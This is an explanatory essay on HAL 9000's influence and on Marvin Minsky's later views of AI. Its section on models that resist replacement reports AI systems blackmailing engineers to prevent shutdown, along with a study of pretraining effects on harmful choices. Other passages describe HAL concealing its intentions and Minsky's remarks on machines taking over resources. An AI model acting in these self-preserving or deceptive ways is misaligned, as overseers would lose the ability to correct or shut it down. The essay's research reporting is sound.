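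The clearest testimony to HAL's influence comes from researchers it attracted to the field. Stork wrote that the film had deeply influenced nearly all the contributors to *HAL's Legacy*. The scene in the pod gave him the idea that a computer might read lips, and he spent years trying to build one that could. He says on the website of Rambus, a chip company, that the film helped lead him to a career in pattern recognition and machine learning. But the contributors to a book about HAL are not a typical group of scientists, and Stork didn't count how many others the film had influenced.

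To measure the film's effect on public opinion, researchers would need answers to the same questions from before and after its release, or a comparison between people who had seen it and similar people who had not. Unease about clever machines also had other causes. Stork recalls that in the 1960s the idea of a computer world chess champion aroused anger and hostility. When the world champion Garry Kasparov beat the best chess computer in 1989, the audience gave him a standing ovation. Campbell wrote that they were grateful to him for "saving human pride". A chess computer can hurt people's pride without threatening anyone's life, so HAL is not needed to explain such a reaction.

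### Does HAL mislead people about AI?

One complaint is that HAL makes AI look dangerous for the wrong reason. According to Bangor University's *AI like HAL 9000 can never exist because real emotions aren’t programmable*, a comment piece for the film's fiftieth anniversary, no programmer could give a machine the feelings HAL appears to have. Stork raised a different worry in his 2020 introduction to Dennett's essay. He expected that for a long time the guilty mind would belong to a "power-hungry human villain using AI", although he added, "but who knows?"

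Dennett's essay contains an answer to the point about emotions. A computer could have internal states that shift its attention and priorities, much as fear does in people, and these states could go wrong whether or not the computer felt anything.

Clarke's explanation depends even less on feelings. A company might tell a customer-service program to answer every question honestly but never mention a defect in its product. If a customer asks about the defect, the program can't obey both instructions, and unless someone has told it which comes first, nobody can be sure what it will do. Although the murders are melodrama, Clarke's officials make this same ordinary mistake with HAL.

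### Models that resist replacement

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, reported behaviour that invited comparison with HAL. They tested 16 leading AI models in fictional crises, some involving a threat to shut the model down. Models from across the industry sometimes took seriously harmful actions, such as blackmailing engineers to prevent a shutdown (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, *Teaching Claude Why*, 2026).

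*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the study as weak evidence that the models wanted to preserve themselves. The researchers designed the scenarios so that a model could protect its goal only by doing harm, and a model might have chosen the harmful action simply to solve a problem. Some models also justified their actions by their value to the organisation, without mentioning their own survival. HAL similarly told Bowman that the mission was too important.

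The likeness is poor in other ways. HAL had harmless alternatives, such as asking Mission Control to release him from the order of secrecy or telling the astronauts the truth. He also hid his intentions, pretending not to hear Bowman and Poole and waiting until Poole was outside to act. The Anthropic study tested only reactions to a sudden crisis, not concealment or long-term planning.

Stories like HAL's may have affected the models, which learn from enormous amounts of text. Leistner (2026), in *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*, reported that Anthropic blamed online fiction for the behaviour. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the general idea by training four versions of a fairly small language model from scratch. One learned from ordinary web text. For another, they removed most writing about AI and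 about hostile non-human characters, giving HAL as an example of what they meant to filter out. The other two learned from ordinary text plus about 1 per cent specially written documents, including news articles, science fiction and film summaries. These documents showed AI systems behaving badly for one version and well for the other.

The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios and asked it to choose between a good action and a harmful one, such as avoiding shutdown. The special documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios, but not the other 1,503.

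| Training text | Harmful choices, situations covered | Harmful choices, situations not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of bad AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of good AI added | 9% | 6% |

Writing about AI did lead the model to make more harmful choices. But the filter removed about 9 per cent of the training documents, including much ordinary discussion of AI, so the drop from 45 to 31 per cent can't be attributed to fiction, let alone to HAL. The extra stories of bad AI raised harmful choices only slightly, to 51 per cent, which is about what a model would score by guessing. They made no difference in situations they did not cover.

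Tice and colleagues then trained all four models further to make them helpful assistants. After this training, the model that had been given extra stories of bad AI made fewer harmful choices than the one trained on ordinary text. The stories of good AI had a more lasting effect. When the instructions also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on those stories chose the harmful action 9 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text.

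## What did Minsky later say about the film's picture of AI?

In 1998 an interviewer asked Minsky where Kubrick and Clarke had been right in their predictions. "On just about everything except for the date," he said. From 1997 until shortly before his death, he explained the delay in much the same way, saying that AI researchers had taken up narrow problems and neglected common sense.

### Why HAL was late

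Minsky gave this explanation in his interview with Stork for *HAL's Legacy*. The book came out in January 1997, the month HAL becomes operational in Clarke's novel. In the film, HAL becomes operational five years earlier. According to Stork's summary of the interview in *HAL Origins*, early progress made researchers overconfident, and they moved on too soon to practical problems such as chess and speech recognition, without finishing the central work of understanding how learning, reasoning and creativity operate in general.

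*Review of HAL's Legacy* (Hubbard, 1997) quotes Minsky as calling the result "collections of dumb specialists in small domains". The computer vision of the time fits this description. In the film, HAL notices that Bowman has left the ship without his helmet. In *Happy Birthday, HAL* (Garfinkel, 1997), Takeo Kanade, the director of a robotics institute at Carnegie Mellon University, says he could probably write a program to notice this if he knew the helmet's shape and colour in advance. Nobody could yet write a program that recognised helmets in general.

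Two other contributors to Stork's book had different explanations. Ray Kurzweil, who developed speech-recognition systems, thought researchers already knew how to achieve AI and only had to wait until they could scan a human brain in enough detail to copy it. Doug Lenat, who ran the Cyc project, thought people first had to enter an enormous amount of commonsense knowledge into a computer by hand, after which it might learn more by reading.

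Minsky's own estimate for a machine with HAL's general intelligence was between 4 and 400 years. The low end of that range was 2001.

In 1998, Minsky told Claudia Dreifus of *The New York Times* that common sense meant knowing perhaps 30 or 50 million things about the world and being able to draw analogies between them. For example, he could see a suitcase in the corner as something to stand on while changing a light bulb. He said he also knew that you can pull something with a string but can't push it, "and no computer knows it." Afflictor's *Could You Get Machines To The Point Where They Can Deal With* reprints part of the interview.

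In *2001*, a January 2001 column for *Scientific American*, Stix (2001) asked how close anyone was to building HAL and answered, "I'm afraid we can't do that". That year Minsky sat on a panel about the film with Clarke, who joined by video. He also gave a talk at the Game Developers Conference called "It's 2001. Where is HAL?" Techdirt's *Where's HAL?* especially praised his criticism of genetic algorithms, which produce programs by random variation and selection.

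Minsky was blunter in an interview that August with Kevin Featherly, a reporter for the news service Newsbytes. Molloy (2001) reposted the interview to a mailing list in *Machines Must Use Their Common Sense*. Minsky was trying to organise a conference of about 20 people interested in commonsense reasoning but could not find that many. He said other researchers were following "about 10 fads". He now put human-level AI between three and 300 years away, depending partly on how many people worked on it. He defended Herbert Simon's 1958 forecast of a world champion chess program within ten years, saying that Simon had wrongly assumed more people would try.

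### "Brain-dead"

In May 2003 *Wired* quoted Minsky as saying that AI had been "brain-dead" since the 1970s. Readers argued about the article online, and Minsky joined a discussion titled *"father" of A.I. bashes kids* (rick++, 2003). He complained that the important parts of what he told the reporter "did not get reported", and posted a longer version.

Minsky mainly criticized expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules to a narrow field such as medicine. They were useful, but researchers had to rebuild nearly everything for each new kind of problem because no system had any commonsense knowledge to carry over. The programs also could not examine their own performance, so they could not work out why they had failed and try something else. Minsky thought this kind of reflection was perhaps what most separated people from other animals.

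He was just as critical of the alternatives. Some researchers built what he called "baby machines", which were supposed to learn from experience, but he thought the machines started with poor methods of learning. "You cannot teach algebra to a cat," he wrote. He also thought that systems based on formal logic were too precise to reason by analogy, and that robot builders had mostly wasted their students' time on loose joints and bad connections.

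The *Wired* article also included an opposing view from Martha Pollack, an AI researcher at the University of Michigan. She said that once her field solved a problem, people stopped thinking of the solution as AI and saw "just another computer system". She had a point, since people were already searching the internet and booking flights by talking to computers over the phone. Minsky objected that each of these programs could do only its own task, but he did not deny that they worked.

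His claim that researchers had neglected common sense is harder to accept as the whole explanation. Lenat had worked on this problem since 1984. In 1983 he had expected that Cyc could start learning English on its own after ten years' work. By 1997 Cyc held more than two million assertions, and he hoped it would reach that point in 2001. In 2003 Minsky judged that Cyc could not compete with a child of two or three. More researchers might have made more progress, but after nearly twenty years the problem was evidently very hard as well as neglected.

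### What a four-year-old can do

In a 2007 interview with Discover, Minsky called the history of AI "a sort of backwards evolution". Early programs proved theorems in logic and did well at calculus, which people find hard. Researchers then tried to write programs that could answer questions about the stories in a first-grade reader, but no machine could do it. For example, he said, a computer might store the fact that people don't want to get wet when it rains, but then have trouble with the fact that they take showers.

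Minsky also told *Discover* that he had advised on how the film's computer should look. He said Kubrick showed him a fancy design covered in coloured labels, which he called beautiful. When Kubrick asked what he really thought, Minsky said that a real computer would be "lots of little black boxes", and Kubrick "scrapped the whole set". If his account is accurate, Minsky helped to shape the room in which Bowman disconnects HAL. Kubrick did reject an elaborate IBM design in 1965, and this may be the same one, but only Minsky connected the change with his remark.

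The following April, Minsky set out his complaint in *2001 is Past, but where is Hal?*, a set of notes for a symposium. He wrote that no program could tell a dog from a cat, recognise the objects in a typical room or answer questions that four-year-olds can. He thought progress had been rapid until about 1980, when the field split into specialties. The notes list a weakness for each: rule-based systems did not scale up well, statistical methods did not support good abstractions, and neural networks did not support "Reflective Thought".

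In NOVA's November 2010 interview *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, Minsky said that a thinking machine needed 20 or 30 ways of solving different kinds of problems, and a higher-level part to work out which kind it faced and choose a method. When asked about Watson, an IBM system that was about to play the quiz show *Jeopardy!* against human champions, he suspected that matching a few key words might often be enough to find an answer "without understanding either the question or the answer". He doubted that Watson would ever know why you can't push something with a string.

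Minsky remained optimistic in principle. In June 2014, when he was 86, he discussed the film in Madrid with the Spanish director Kike Maíllo. In the video, which the BBVA Foundation later released with *‘2001’ and artificial intelligence* (2018), he praises Kubrick's "very sensitive treatment of speculations about the future". He said that a computer like HAL was still a long way off but that the idea was not far-fetched. He blamed the lack of thinking machines on a shortage of money and people.

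### What did he say about the killing?

Nearly all of these remarks are about HAL's abilities. Minsky said very little about why HAL kills, and he did not know the plot when he advised Kubrick. He came closest to the subject in 1998, when Dreifus said HAL had developed "a lethal jealousy" of an astronaut and asked how far away a jealous machine was.

Minsky replied, "We could be five minutes from it, but it would be so stupid that ..." Although HAL was fictional, he saw no reason why HAL shouldn't be jealous. His old colleague John McCarthy thought people could build smart machines without humanlike emotions, but Minsky expected that they would have to "go to great lengths" to keep such machines from becoming acquisitive and needing to control things. He explained that solving a problem takes resources, but the printed answer trails off after "and if there are limited resources . . ."

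Jealousy plays no part in either Clarke's or Kubrick's explanation of HAL's revolt, and Minsky did not correct the question. But his argument about resources doesn't depend on jealousy, and it fits HAL's behaviour fairly well, though he did not apply it to the murders himself. A computer with a mission to complete needs to keep running and to control the ship, so people who threaten to disconnect it are in the way.

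Elsewhere he gave starker warnings. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as saying that if we were lucky, computers in control might keep people as pets. In their AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig credit him with the idea that a machine set to prove the Riemann hypothesis might take over the Earth's resources to build more computers. Yet in August 2001, when Featherly raised the fear that intelligent machines might overpower humanity, Minsky dismissed it as a concern of "deconstructionists and strange humanists". He welcomed the prospect of machines smarter than people, and had written in 1994 that robots would inherit the Earth as "our children".

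### "Minsky and Good"

In Clarke's novel, Minsky has a part in HAL's invention. He and I. J. Good show in the 1980s how neural networks can generate themselves under the control of a learning program, which lets engineers grow an artificial brain much as a human brain develops. Nobody knows exactly how any particular artificial brain works, and the details would be far too complicated to understand anyway.

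It was a reasonable guess for 1968, given that Minsky had built one of the first neural networks. But he was already turning against the idea. In 1969 he and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what simple networks cannot compute. By 2001, when the film is set, he considered neural networks a fad. He imitated a researcher who reads about them and thinks that if you build a baby learning machine and "just expose it to a lot, it'll get smarter".

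Minsky thought neural networks were useful for low-level work, but that their numerical connections were "opaque to high-level reasoning". A program could not look at a number on a connection and work out what it meant. A diagram in his 2008 notes arranges the ways a mind might represent knowledge, with stories at the top and neural networks close to the bottom.

Clarke's novel was closer to the truth about how AI would be built. Today's most capable AI systems are large neural networks that get their abilities mainly from training on enormous amounts of text and images, followed by further training on tasks. This is very close to the idea that Minsky mocked in 2001. The novel was also right that people would build such systems without understanding in detail how they work.

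The novel's history is otherwise wrong. In the 1980s, researchers did popularise backpropagation, which works out how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. Most networks still learn with it, but Minsky and Good did not invent it, and the great advances came decades later with far more data and computing power. Engineers also design a network's overall layout before training, so it does not grow as a brain does.

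Minsky was right that a machine like HAL would need a vast store of common sense, but wrong about how it would get one. Language models picked up most of theirs from ordinary writing, so nobody had to type it in, as Lenat proposed, or scan a brain, as Kurzweil proposed. Minsky's idea of a machine with many methods was also partly right, since a current model can reason through a problem in words, write a program to solve it or look up the answer, and switch methods when one fails. But he expected people to design the part that chooses between methods, and in these models it came largely from training.

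### His forecasts in 2026

Most of Minsky's examples of what computers could not do are now out of date. Neural networks learned to tell dogs from cats within a few years of his 2008 notes, and any leading chatbot can explain why you can't push something with a string or why someone who avoids the rain might still take a shower.

A large set of new questions is a better test than a few famous examples. *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy. Kelly and colleagues built the questions from ones that some model had already got wrong, so the exam is harder for models than a random selection would be. The five best models still answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try.

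The five models did worse when they had to be right every time, averaging 86 per cent across repeated tries and close variants of the same question. Errors in visual perception caused 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text questions. Minsky's examples about seeing have therefore held up better than those about strings and rain, although models can now do what he asked for in 2008.

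Minsky's estimates of when human-level AI would arrive were too wide to be of much use. He was more specific in August 2001, when he thought machines might do a considerable amount of commonsense reasoning in 10 to 15 years, "and then things might take off". That was somewhat early, since language models became good at commonsense reasoning only in the 2020s. He came closer in *The Turing Option*, the 1992 novel he wrote with Harry Harrison, in which true AI arrives in 2023.

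Minsky was proudest of a prediction he remembered making to Kubrick at the studio, that computers in 2001 would speak well but understand little. "And that turned out to be true as a matter of fact," he told Web of Stories in 2011. He was right about how little they would understand, but he slightly overstated how well they would speak. Stork wrote in 1997 that speech systems managed single words and short phrases adequately but could not reproduce the stress and intonation of whole sentences.

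The forecast no longer describes the best systems. In 2008, Minsky wrote that someone who understands a thing in only one way does not "really" understand it at all. A model that can answer a question but fails on a slightly different version does not meet that standard. By this standard, the leading models understand most of what they say about everyday matters, but less consistently than their fluency suggests.
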